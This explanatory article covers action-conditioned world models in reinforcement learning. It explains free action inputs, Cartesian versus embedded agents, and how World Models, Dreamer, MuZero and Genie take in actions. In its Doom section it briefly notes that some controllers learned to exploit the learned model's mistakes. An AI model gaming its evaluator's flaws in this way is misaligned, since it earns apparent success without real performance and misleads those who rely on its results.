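# Action-conditioned world models: the agent's action as a free input

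## What does it mean for a world model to take the action as a free input?

A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations of an environment, future rewards, or the internal states from which both follow. Engineers build world models so that a machine can predict the results of a course of action before starting it. The best-known ones are action-conditioned, meaning that each prediction depends on an action supplied from outside the model. The model predicts what happens after the action but does not predict the action itself.

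Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, starts from the complaint that the field has no consensus on what a world model is or should predict. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of machines that learn to act from reward, mostly agree on the narrower question of where the action comes from. The agent chooses it, and the model computes the result. The remaining questions are what a designer gains by leaving the action open and which facts about the agent the model omits as a result.

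### A robot in a corridor

A small robot drives along a corridor three squares long, with a wall at each end. The robot is the agent, the thing that chooses, and the corridor is its environment. At each step the robot picks an action, left or right, and then gets an observation from its only sensor, which registers a bump when the robot drives into a wall and otherwise nothing. One time in ten the wheels slip, and the robot stays where it is without a bump. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. The policy is the rule the robot uses to pick its actions from the history. A simple policy is to drive right until it bumps into a wall, then left until it bumps into the other, and so on.

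An action-conditioned world model of this corridor is a rule for computing

p(next observation | history, action)

which reads aloud as "the probability of the next observation, given the history so far and the action now". What the model predicts stands to the left of the bar, and what it takes as given stands to the right.

Suppose the robot starts in the leftmost square and drives right twice without a bump. Because its wheels may have slipped, the chances are 0.81 that it is in the right-hand square, 0.18 that it is in the middle and 0.01 that it has not moved. If the next action is "right", the probability of a bump is 0.81 × 0.9, or 0.729. If the next action is "left", it is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009. The same model computes both numbers from the same history, changing only the action, and neither number is the probability that the robot will choose "left".

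A free input, also called an exogenous input, is a variable that the model takes as given and has no rule for predicting. The corridor model has an input for the action but no equation that predicts it. Past actions appear in the model as recorded facts in the history, so only the present and future actions are free. To predict a chain of ten steps, called a rollout, the model can feed its own predicted observations back into the history, but the ten actions have to come from outside the model.

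The three position probabilities in the example are a simple case of a latent state, a compact internal summary of the history. The model uses this summary to make predictions. A model could predict equally well from the whole history, but storing it would take much more memory.

Adding up the numbers shows how an environment model differs from an ordinary probability distribution. For the action "right", the chances of a bump and of no bump sum to one, and the same holds for "left". Add up all four and the total is two. They form a separate distribution for each action, with nothing to weigh the actions against each other. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mark the difference with a double bar: ν(e ‖ a) is the probability that the environment ν produces the percepts e (observations together with rewards) when the agent takes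 the actions a. To get one proper distribution over whole histories, one has to multiply in a policy, usually written π:

p(action, next observation | history) = π(action | history) × p(next observation | history, action)

If the robot turns right four times in five, the probability that it turns right and bumps is 0.8 × 0.729, or about 0.58. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the choice of π is arbitrary here. It could give every action equal probability or use any other split, and the environment's factor, 0.729, would stay the same. The action is therefore free in the precise sense that an environment model is equally compatible with every policy.

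Calling the action "exogenous" means that the model doesn't represent what causes it. The robot's actual actions have causes, such as its program and its sensor readings, but the corridor model leaves them out. Taking the action as a free input also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. A model learns from recorded histories in which some policy, called the behaviour policy, chose the actions. How that policy chose them partly determines whether a prediction conditional on an action matches what would happen if the robot took that action.

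In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) want simulated worlds for testing AI agents before release, so they need a description of the world that holds for any agent placed in it. They build this freedom into their definition of an "interface", which consists of one probability distribution over outcome sequences for each possible sequence of actions. The definition includes nothing about the agent's architecture, computing power or inner workings. In the interfaces they model, outcomes up to a given time may depend only on actions up to that time. For example, a bump at step three cannot depend on what the robot does at step four. If the actions make no difference because the agent only watches, the model reduces to a hidden Markov model, the standard description of a process that runs by itself behind noisy observations.

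### Three things one can model

Conditioning a world model on the action is one modelling choice among several. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) argue in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* that one should ask which relation between actions and observations a model captures before asking which variables it predicts. They distinguish an environment model, an agent model and a joint model, all of which have access to the history.

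| Model | Takes as given | Predicts | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment model | Future actions | Future observations | If the robot drives right, how likely is a bump? |
| Agent model | Future observations | Future actions | If there is a bump, how likely is the robot to turn left? |
| Joint model | Nothing beyond the history | Future actions and observations together | How likely is the robot to drive right and bump? |

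Baltieri and colleagues call all of these world models, though most of the literature uses the term only for the environment model. The agent model also has a free input, the observations. It describes how the robot would react to any sequence of bumps, including sequences that no real corridor would produce. Only the joint model has no free input, so it gives no way to try a different action. Given a history, it generates both the actions and the observations that follow. When the agent can see the full state of its environment and follows a fixed policy, the joint model is a plain Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state.

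These models also need to store different information. With the back-and-forth policy, predicting the robot's next action requires only its current direction, while predicting a bump requires an estimate of the robot's position. A latent state that is adequate for one purpose can therefore be useless for the other. For this reason, Baltieri and colleagues advise anyone who finds a "belief state" inside a trained network to ask first what it is a state of. They also prove results about how the joint model relates to an environment model restricted to the actions the agent actually takes.

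It is easy to confuse a world model that takes the agent's action as an input with one that also predicts it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes the model's core task as compressing the joint distribution of physical observations and agent actions. A model of that distribution includes a prediction of what the agent will do. A few pages later, the paper formalises the setting with a transition rule that takes the action as given and leaves the choice to the agent, so a reader could take either one to be the world model. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, is stricter. In its notation, the policy queries the world model but is not part of it.

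Even their scheme has one component, the inverse dynamics model, with the action on the left of the conditioning bar. It infers an action from the latent states before and after that action. Because it needs the resulting state as input, it can't help predict which way the robot will go.

### The Cartesian boundary and the embedded agent

Treating the action as a free input fits naturally with the assumption that the agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. This assumption is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Button presses go in and pixels come out, so Alexei can treat the game as a function and look for the inputs that score best. He never has to think about himself, because he is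 not in the game. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, is Alexei's theoretical counterpart. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because its actions respond to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

The modeller has some choice about where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) borrows Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on the activity. The corridor robot has the same ambiguity. If the boundary encloses only its control program, the action is a command to the motors, and wheel slip is part of the environment. If the boundary encloses the whole machine, the action is the movement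 itself, and the environment model no longer includes slip. This choice can change even something as basic as the optimal policy.

An embedded agent, by contrast, is a physical part of the world it reasons about. In Demski and Garrabrant's account, it has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Any real robot is embedded in this way. Its program sits on a chip that a hard enough bump could damage, and it may meet another robot running the same program. Demski and Garrabrant's example is Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. The action she takes is a fact about that world, just as the position of the walls is. Unlike Alexei, who can compare a function's outputs for different inputs, Emmy does only one thing in her world, and Demski and Garrabrant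 concede that it is unclear what it means for her to "choose" an action that is better than the rest.

A joint model of actions and observations is close to embeddedness but falls short of it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "decoupled" agents, which hold beliefs about an environment, with embedded agents, which hold beliefs about a "universe" that includes their own policy. Its embedded agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, and the paper presents this self-prediction as the key step towards embeddedness. A joint model removes the free input but keeps a fixed list of actions, a fixed list of observations and a clean channel between them, and Emmy has no such channel.

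Some formalisms go further. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent. In an earlier proposal by Orseau and Ring, the agent is, at the extreme, just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this proposal seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

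Treating the action as a free input is a simplification, and someone who uses it can still hold that the robot is part of the physical world. The simplification seems harmless in a corridor where nothing reacts to the robot's program.

### Where the free input came from

The design is older than machine learning. Control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and thermostats, describes a system by a state equation

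x' = f(x, u)

where x is the state of the system, u is the control input and x' is the next state (or, in continuous time, the rate at which the state changes). For a pole balanced on a cart, x holds the positions and speeds of cart and pole, and u is the push on the cart. The function f contains no rule for u because finding one is the engineer's job. The controller is a separate equation that computes u from x. Sutton, Barto and Williams, in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, made the kinship with reinforcement learning explicit: both deal with a controlled system and a quantity to maximise or minimise.

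Around 1990, several researchers replaced the hand-written f with a learned one and kept u as an input. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, Schmidhuber used two recurrent networks, which have memory. The controller network turned inputs into actions. The model network took the last input and the controller's current output and predicted the next input, including "pain" and "pleasure" units that carried the reward. The model's training error counted only mistakes about inputs, so the model was not trained to predict actions. Schmidhuber then used the model to calculate how each weight in the controller affected future pain, and adjusted the controller accordingly.

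In one experiment, the task was to balance a pole on a cart without information about speeds. Results were best when the system's known differential equations replaced the learned model. Before learning, the pole fell after about 25 time steps on average; within a few hundred trials, some runs lasted more than 1,000. The equations could replace the model because a learned model and a textbook state equation take the action in the same way. Schmidhuber also recognized early that a controller that keeps choosing the same action prevents the model from learning what the alternatives would do.

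Sutton's Dyna, from the same year, shows the separation in its architecture. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes four components: a policy, the world, a world model and an evaluation function that scores states. A switch sends the policy's action to either the world or the world model, and the same learning rule is applied to the result. The switch works because the model mimics the world's one-step behaviour, taking an action and returning a next state and reward. Sutton tested this on a six-by-nine-square maze with four possible moves. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, the system had generally found the optimal path by its fourth trip from start to goal.

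In a variant, Dyna-Q, the imagined actions were random and included some that the system had never tried. Sutton had to assume that an untried action earned no reward and left the state unchanged. The model accepted any action as input, even when there was no experience to base the prediction on.

Thrun, Möller and Linden extended the idea to whole plans. They chained copies of a model network, fed each copy one action of the plan and the state predicted by the previous copy, and used the resulting sequence of predicted rewards to measure the plan's quality. This procedure is now called a rollout. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) distills ideas from papers published between 1990 and 2015 on recurrent world models and controllers. It keeps the earlier division between a large network that predicts and a small controller that acts.

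## How do World Models, Dreamer, MuZero and Genie take in the action?

*World Models* takes in the action only as an input to the network that predicts the next moment. Dreamer, MuZero and Genie also have such an input. They differ in what counts as an action and in how much the part that predicts the world shares with the part that picks actions.

### World Models: a small controller outside the model

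Ha and Schmidhuber built their agent from three networks. The first, a variational autoencoder, compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers z, the frame's code, and can redraw a rough version of the frame from it. The second is a recurrent network with a memory h. It takes the present code, the present action and the memory, and computes a probability distribution over the next code:

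P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

The third network, the controller, computes the action from the code and the memory with one linear formula:

aₜ = W[zₜ hₜ] + b

The distribution over the next code is a mixture of five Gaussians, or bell curves, with different centres and weights, so it can represent distinct outcomes. In one of the test games, for example, a monster may shoot a fireball or stay put, and a single bell curve would be centred somewhere between the two. The action also goes into the update that turns hₜ into hₜ₊₁, so a left turn affects the predictions for every later frame.

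Each network has its own training signal. The autoencoder minimises the squared difference between each frame and its redrawn copy, plus a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. The recurrent network minimises

−ln P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

over the recorded steps, so it improves by giving more probability to the codes that actually came next. The action appears only to the right of the bar, and neither loss has a term for predicting it. An evolutionary algorithm tunes the controller separately. It scores 64 candidate controllers by their average reward over 16 runs each and shifts the next generation towards the best ones. This is practical because the controller is tiny: 867 parameters in the car-racing version, against 4.3 million in the autoencoder and 422,368 in the recurrent network.

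To collect training data, Ha and Schmidhuber let a random policy play each game 10,000 times and recorded what it did. In the car-racing game, an action is three numbers: steering from −1 to 1, and accelerator and brake from 0 to 1. The controller then learned in the real game, not from imagined driving, and the recurrent network only supplied it with features. The controller scored 632 on average with the code alone and 906 with the memory as well, above the 900 that counts as solving the task.

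In the second game, a version of Doom in which the player dodges fireballs, the controller learned entirely inside the model. The recurrent network also predicted whether the player would die in the next frame. At each imagined step, the controller supplied an action, the network drew the next code at random from its distribution, and that code went back to the controller. In the real game, the best controller survived for an average of 1,092 time steps, above the 750 that count as solving the task, though some earlier controllers had learned to exploit the model's mistakes. The actions need not come from the controller. In an online demonstration of the car-racing model, a visitor can override the steering and the rollout continues.

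For harder tasks, the same paper proposes a recurrent network that models

P(xₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁, dₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ, hₜ)

where x is the frame, r the reward and d the signal that the game has ended. The present action is still an input, but the next action is now among the outputs. Ha and Schmidhuber wanted the large network to absorb skills such as walking by imitating the controller, which could then concentrate on higher-level decisions. A network of this kind can produce a rollout without any outside supply of actions, so it is a joint model. Google's *Ask a Techspert* credits Ha and Schmidhuber's paper with popularising the term "world model", and that paper already contains a design that gives up the free input.

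### Dreamer: an actor that works from the model's state

With Dreamer, imagination became the ordinary way to train the controller. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, gave the agent a latent state s and two ways of computing it:

with an observation: p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

without one: q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Dreamer computes the state sₜ with one of two models, both of which take the previous action as an input. On recorded experience, it uses the representation model, which also takes in the image oₜ. In imagination, where there is no image, it uses the transition model. Two other networks take only the state as input. One predicts the reward, q(rₜ | sₜ), and the other, the actor, gives a distribution over actions, q(aₜ | sₜ).

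Training adjusts the world model to maximise

ln q(oₜ | sₜ) + ln q(rₜ | sₜ) − β KL( p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) ‖ q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) )

The first two terms favour states that allow an accurate reconstruction of the image and the reward. The third, weighted by β, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It penalises the transition model for failing to predict what the image then shows. Suppose the corridor robot has a camera and drives right from the leftmost square. A good transition model gives probability 0.9 to the middle square and 0.1 to the leftmost. If the image shows the robot in the middle, the divergence is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. If the wheels slipped and the image shows it still in the leftmost square, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. For the action "left" from the same starting square, the model should give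 the leftmost square probability 1.

To train the actor, Dreamer starts from a state in its recorded experience and alternates between the actor, which chooses an action, and the transition model, which predicts the next state, for a fixed number of steps. A value network estimates the reward still to come after the last step. Because all these components are neural networks, Dreamer can calculate how a small change in each imagined action would have changed the estimated value, and it adjusts the actor accordingly. Schmidhuber's 1990 controller used its model in much the same way. The world model's weights stay fixed during this phase. The actor also chooses actions in the real environment, with some random noise added for exploration, and Dreamer records the results. After a few random episodes at the start, the world model therefore trains on actions from earlier versions of the actor.

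The latent state has a deterministic part h and a random part z, an arrangement known as a recurrent state-space model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, give its equations for the third generation, DreamerV3:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), when there is an image xₜ

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ), when there is none

The sign "~" means "drawn at random from". The deterministic part, h, can carry information over many steps without random draws corrupting it, and the random part, z, lets one history lead to several futures. In the corridor, h would record that the robot tried to go right, and z would determine whether the wheels slipped. The action appears only in the first line, so it affects the predicted image, the reward and the signal that the episode continues only through h.

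DreamerV3's world model minimises

prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The prediction loss is the negative log probability of the real image, reward and continuation signal. The other two losses measure the divergence between q and p for the random part. The dynamics loss adjusts the predictor p towards the encoder q's output for the image, and the representation loss adjusts the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. Training ignores either loss when it is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). In the camera example, a slip would lead to a correction, but a normal move would not. As in the first Dreamer, no term trains the model to predict actions.

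DreamerV3 trains its actor on imagined rollouts of 16 steps. Actions become more likely if they led to a better return than the value network predicted, and less likely if they led to a worse one. The actor no longer learns by tracing the effect of each action back through the model. DreamerV3 imagines rollouts only in training. When it acts for real, it draws each action directly from the actor.

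### Dreamer 4: actions for only some of the video

Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, in which each element of a sequence can draw directly on the elements before it. The sequence alternates actions with compressed video frames. In Minecraft, the main test game, an action combines 23 on-off keys with one of 121 mouse movements. The network turns each component into vectors and adds them to a learned vector that is the same at every step.

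During training, the network has to restore damaged frames. Each clean code z becomes a mixture with random noise,

z̃ = (1 − τ) × noise + τz

where τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the undamaged code. Given the damaged codes and the actions, the network computes an estimate ẑ of the clean ones, and the basic loss is the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖². A companion term teaches the network to cover in one large step what would otherwise take two smaller ones, which is why it can generate a frame in four passes. Lightly damaged frames count for more, with a weight of 0.9τ + 0.1. The actions receive no noise, and no part of this loss requires the network to reproduce them.

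Most video on the internet has no record of the actions behind it. For such video, Dreamer 4 leaves out the keys and the mouse and keeps only the learned vector, which acts as a placeholder. The prediction then has to average over whatever the player might have done. If the corridor robot drives right four times in five, the placeholder prediction of a bump in the earlier example is

0.8 × 0.729 + 0.2 × 0.009 ≈ 0.585

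Unlike 0.729 and 0.009, this number depends on the robot's policy. Training on the labelled video lets the network separate the average into its parts.

Hafner and colleagues measured how much action-labelled video the model needs. They trained versions of it on the same 2,541 hours of Minecraft play but supplied the actions for only some of those hours. They then scored 16 predicted frames against the real ones, setting 0% as the score of a model trained with no action labels and 100% as the score of a model trained with all of them. With 10 hours of labels, the model reached 53% on PSNR, which compares images pixel by pixel, and 75% on SSIM, which compares their local structure. With 100 hours, it reached 85% on PSNR and 100% on SSIM.

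In a further test, the model received actions only for Minecraft's Overworld, with its forests, deserts and oceans. It still reached 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM in the lava-filled Nether and the black-towered End, which it had seen only in unlabelled video. The comparison frames came from human play, so these scores measure accuracy for actions that players took there.

The policy is no longer a separate network, as one transformer now holds both an environment model and an agent model. After the first phase of training, Hafner and colleagues inserted extra elements, called agent tokens, into the transformer's sequence. These carry a description of the current task, and the system predicts actions and rewards from them. At first it learns to imitate the recorded players. The agent tokens can use information from the frames and actions, but nothing else in the sequence can use information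 from the agent tokens. Otherwise, the transformer could learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find diamonds, and predict them whatever the player did. Similarly, the frame loss applies only to evenly sampled footage and excludes clips selected for success, because training on those would make the model's predictions too optimistic.

In the last phase, the policy supplies the actions for imagined rollouts, and reinforcement learning improves the policy while the transformer stays frozen. The resulting agent has mined diamonds in the real game. A person can also play inside the model with a mouse and keyboard.

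### MuZero: a model that never redraws the world

World Models and Dreamer learn partly by reconstructing what their sensors registered. DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, does without this. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, define three functions:

representation: s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

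dynamics: rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

prediction: pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

The representation function turns the observations so far into a hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function takes any hidden state and returns a policy p, the probability of each action, and a value v, an estimate of the reward still to come. The subscript k counts imagined steps from the present.

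In MuZero, hypothetical actions, which can be chosen freely from a₁ onward, enter only through the dynamics function g. In Go, MuZero encodes the action as a board-sized grid of zeros with a single one where the stone goes, and stacks this grid on top of the hidden state. In the Atari games, the representation function h also receives past actions, because pressing a button does not always visibly change the screen.

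In training, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game and feeds the next five recorded actions to g, one after another. The loss adds up the errors at each step:

Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error) + a penalty on large weights

The reward target is the reward the game gave. In board games, the value target is the final result. In Atari, it is the reward over the next ten steps plus an estimate of all later reward. Before each real move, MuZero runs a tree search that tries out sequences of moves. The policy target is the share of those sequences that began with each action.

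MuZero's training loss has no term that compares the hidden state with an image or a board. If the corridor robot earned a reward only for bumping into the right-hand wall, the hidden state could leave out the colour of the floor and anything else that affects neither the reward nor the choice of action. MuZero still counts as a world model because it predicts rewards and internal states, but it could not generate a picture of the corridor.

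MuZero also predicts actions, and these predictions are more closely tied to its model than Dreamer's are. Training on errors in p changes the weights of h and g as well as f, so the hidden state has to carry information about which moves the search will select. The action is still a free input because g does not take p as an input. Given the same hidden state and move, g returns the same result however likely p rates the move, and the search can try unlikely moves too. The value, however, estimates what will happen if MuZero keeps playing in its usual way, so a change of policy can make it wrong even where g is still right.

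MuZero's search supplies the actions in imagination, using p and v to decide which branches to explore further. In real play, MuZero chooses among the moves that the search visited most. In chess, the search also supplies the opponent's moves. The sequence of moves passed to g alternates between the two players, and g has no rule for how an opponent replies, so the search works out the replies with the same p and v, taken from the opponent's side. The opponent's moves are therefore free inputs like MuZero's own, although another player would normally be part of the environment.

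This design has more trouble with chance, since g returns a single next state for each action. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) therefore splits the step in two. The action first leads to an intermediate state. From that state, the model predicts a distribution over a small set of chance codes, and the code drawn from it determines the next state. For the corridor robot, "right" would be the action, and "slip" and "grip" would be the chance codes. During training, an encoder infers the code from the next observation.

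### Genie: actions inferred from video

Genie also uses a small set of inferred codes, but they represent the actions themselves. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained it on about 30,000 hours of platform-game video from the internet. The videos came with no record of which buttons the players had pressed, so the model had to learn its own set of actions.

A latent action model does this by compressing the difference between past and future. Its encoder takes the frames so far and the next frame, and outputs a vector. The system replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a codebook of eight, and this entry is the latent action ãₜ. A decoder then has to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the latent actions alone:

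x̂ₜ₊₁ = D(x₁, …, xₜ, ã₁, …, ãₜ)

The loss is the error in the predicted frame, plus terms that pull the encoder's outputs and the codebook entries towards each other.

This works because the codebook is small. If the encoder could send any vector, it could pass the whole next frame to the decoder, and the "action" would be a copy of the outcome. With eight codes, it can send only three bits per step. The encoder does best by using them to encode whatever the past frames don't determine. In a platform game, that is mostly the player's move, although chance events can end up in the codes as well. This kind of encoder is close to the inverse dynamics model in Chu and colleagues' scheme.

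The part that generates video is a separate transformer. Another network first turns each frame into a grid of discrete tokens z, and the transformer minimises

−ln P(zₜ₊₁ | z₁, …, zₜ, ã₁, …, ãₜ)

for tokens that the training procedure has hidden from it. Many video models attach the action to the frame as an extra piece of input. Bruce and colleagues found that adding the latent action's vector to the frame's own vectors gave users better control. To measure control, they generated the same clip once with the inferred latent actions and once with random ones, and checked how much further the random version strayed from the real video. A model that ignored its action input would show no difference.

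When someone plays, there is no next frame to infer an action from, so Genie discards the encoder and decoder and keeps the codebook. The user supplies a starting image and a number from 0 to 7, the transformer generates the next frame, and the user picks again. The numbers have no labels, so the user learns by trial which one means "jump".

An artificial agent can fill the same role. Bruce and colleagues used the encoder to label videos of expert play in the game CoinRun with latent actions, then trained a policy to predict those actions from the frames. About 200 examples with real button presses were enough to translate the latent actions into the game's controls.

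### Later Genies: typed events as a second free input

Genie 2 takes keyboard and mouse commands as actions. According to Google DeepMind (2024), it generates compressed frames one at a time from past frames and actions. It strengthens the effect of the action with classifier-free guidance, which compares a prediction made with the action to one made without it and exaggerates the difference. Google DeepMind's demonstrations include videos that start from the same frame and diverge because a human player pressed different keys.

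Genie 3, from 2025, added typed instructions that change the world while it runs. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* describes a demonstration in which a prompt put a herd of deer on a ski run. Hafner and colleagues could not compare Genie 3 with Dreamer 4 because its only direct actions were camera movements and one general "interact" button. Google also had its SIMA agent pursue goals inside Genie 3. According to a Google statement in TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, the model is "not aware of the agent's goal" and simulates the future from the agent's actions. Dreamer 4 also keeps the task description out of its frame predictions so that they don't depend on the goal.

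Genie 4, which Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, announced in October 2026, extends what a prompt can do. On Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, the live controls include changing the weather, adding characters and moving the camera. One can write such a model as

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, aₜ, cₜ)

where a is the user's movement command and c is the typed text. A snowstorm is nobody's action in the simulated world, yet it is now a free input just as a step to the left is. The text differs from the movement command in being optional. If the user types nothing, the model has to predict the weather itself, along with the behaviour of the other people in the scene.

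Typed text can also state the result of an action, which the model would otherwise have to predict. A motor command leaves the result open, since a robot that tries to drive right may slip. In one of Google DeepMind's sample prompts, a robot arm dispenses liquid from a pipette into a lab plate and sets off tiny sparks. Genie 4 has to show the liquid and sparks convincingly, but it does not have to work out whether the arm's movements would have produced them. The same applies to an experiment in which the language model Gemini 4 Argon plans a robot's task and passes each step to Genie 4 as a text caption. If the captions themselves describe success, a video of the plan succeeding is weak evidence that the plan would succeed.

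These text inputs can also come from another model. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a complicated prompt into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user intervenes. Gemini acts as a policy for events, choosing each one based on what has happened so far. It is separate from the world model, like the controller in *World Models* (2018).

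| System | Form of the action | Source of the training actions | What the model predicts | Does any part predict actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Models | Steering, accelerator and brake, or a move left or right | A random policy | The next frame's code and, in Doom, the player's death | The controller picks them. The recurrent network predicts them only in a proposed variant. |
| Dreamer | Motor commands or game controls; keys and mouse in Dreamer 4's Minecraft | Earlier versions of its own actor; human players for Dreamer 4, with labels needed for only part of the video | Latent states, images and rewards | Yes, the actor. In Dreamer 4 it shares a transformer with the world model, but the frame predictions cannot draw on it. |
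| MuZero | A board move or a game button | Its own search in earlier games | Hidden states, rewards, values and a policy | Yes, the prediction function, though the dynamics function does not use its output. |
| Genie | One of eight latent codes in the first version; movement controls and typed text in Genie 4 | In the first version, an encoder that infers them from video | The next frames and, in Genie 4, sound | The first version's encoder infers past actions but not the user's next one. In Genie 4, Gemini can choose the typed events. |

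## Why is it cheap to imagine what other actions would lead to?

In World Models, Dreamer, MuZero and Genie, trying a different action means changing one input and running the model again. Trying it in the real environment takes time, may break something and often can't be undone. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that researchers who own a simulator can generate millions of trajectories at negligible marginal cost. A learned model offers a similar advantage where nobody has written a simulator. Someone still has to collect the data and train the model first, so the savings apply only to each action tried afterward.

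### Where the saving comes from

A model can restart from any stored state. A real robot at the right-hand end of the corridor has to drive back before it can try something else from the left-hand end, but the model can start there again from the saved latent state. To train Dreamer's actor, Hafner and colleagues drew 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps each and started an imagined rollout from each of the 2,500 states. At 15 steps per rollout, each update used 37,500 imagined steps.

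Those rollouts don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can compute them in parallel. Dreamer predicts latent states, which take up far less memory than images, so thousands of rollouts fit on one processor at once.

A new action also requires no retraining, because the same weights serve for every action. Without a model, an engineer can judge a new policy from old records by importance sampling, a standard method that gives more weight to the recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to produce. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) point out in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* that the estimate becomes very noisy when the two policies differ a lot. If the recorded robot turned left one time in five and the new policy turns left five times running, only one five-step record in 3,125 is of any use. A model can roll out the new policy immediately,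 though its predictions may be poor for actions that are rare in the data.

Gradients reduce the computation further. An action in Dreamer's control tasks consists of up to 12 numbers, so a 15-step rollout contains up to 180. Testing how each number affects the imagined reward would require changing them one at a time and repeating the rollout up to 180 times. Backpropagation, which traces a neural network's output back to its inputs, computes all these effects in one backward pass. An agent can't backpropagate through the real world. However, DreamerV3 trains its actor without these gradients, so imagination can be worthwhile without them.

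The planner also doesn't have to work out what the agent would do. This matters most when choosing an action takes a lot of computation. MuZero, for example, runs a long search before each move in Go, but its dynamics function takes the move as an input. A model that had to predict MuZero's exact move before predicting the next position would have to repeat the search or rely on a faster network's approximation.

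### A plan the agent would rarely follow

A joint model, which predicts actions and observations together, shows how large this last saving can be. Suppose the corridor robot turns left with probability 0.05 at each step, and an engineer wants to know what would happen if it turned left three times in a row. The naive method is to generate three-step histories from the joint model and keep those in which the plan happens to occur. The chance of that is

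0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. With a free input, the engineer supplies "left, left, left" and gets an example from the first rollout.

One example isn't enough to estimate a probability, since the wheels sometimes slip. To get 100 examples, the environment model needs 100 rollouts and the naive method needs 800,000 samples on average. Each further step in the plan multiplies the number of samples the naive method needs by 20, while the environment model still needs 100 rollouts.

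Better inference methods reduce the computation a joint model needs. The engineer can draw the first action repeatedly until "left" comes up, which takes 20 draws on average, then draw an observation and go on to the second action. The whole plan now takes about 60 action draws. If the joint model generates actions and observations in turn, the engineer can instead set each action to "left" and use the model to predict only the observations. The joint model is then being used as an environment model, so it takes about as much computation as one.

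Some robot models support this directly. According to *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), *Unified World Models* handles video and actions as separately controlled parts of one network, so it can act as a policy, a forward model or an inverse model. The factor of 8,000 therefore comes from naive sampling, and a joint model can avoid it. This is harder in a video model where the agent's movements appear only in the frames, because there is no separate action to overwrite.

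### Imagined practice and imagined search

Dreamer imagines the results of actions during training, while PlaNet, an agent that learns the same kind of world model, plans afresh before every action. Hafner and colleagues compared the two on 20 simulated control tasks. Dreamer took about 3 hours of computing per million environment steps, and PlaNet took 11. After 5 million environment steps, Dreamer reached an average score of 823, against 332 for PlaNet. D4PG, a strong agent that learned without a world model, scored 786 after 100 million steps, 20 times as many as Dreamer used.

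MuZero also imagines moves while it plays. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. Each simulation follows imagined moves to a position the search has not yet examined, then evaluates that position. In Go, MuZero played as well as its predecessor AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules, even when the search ran for up to 10 seconds per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training.

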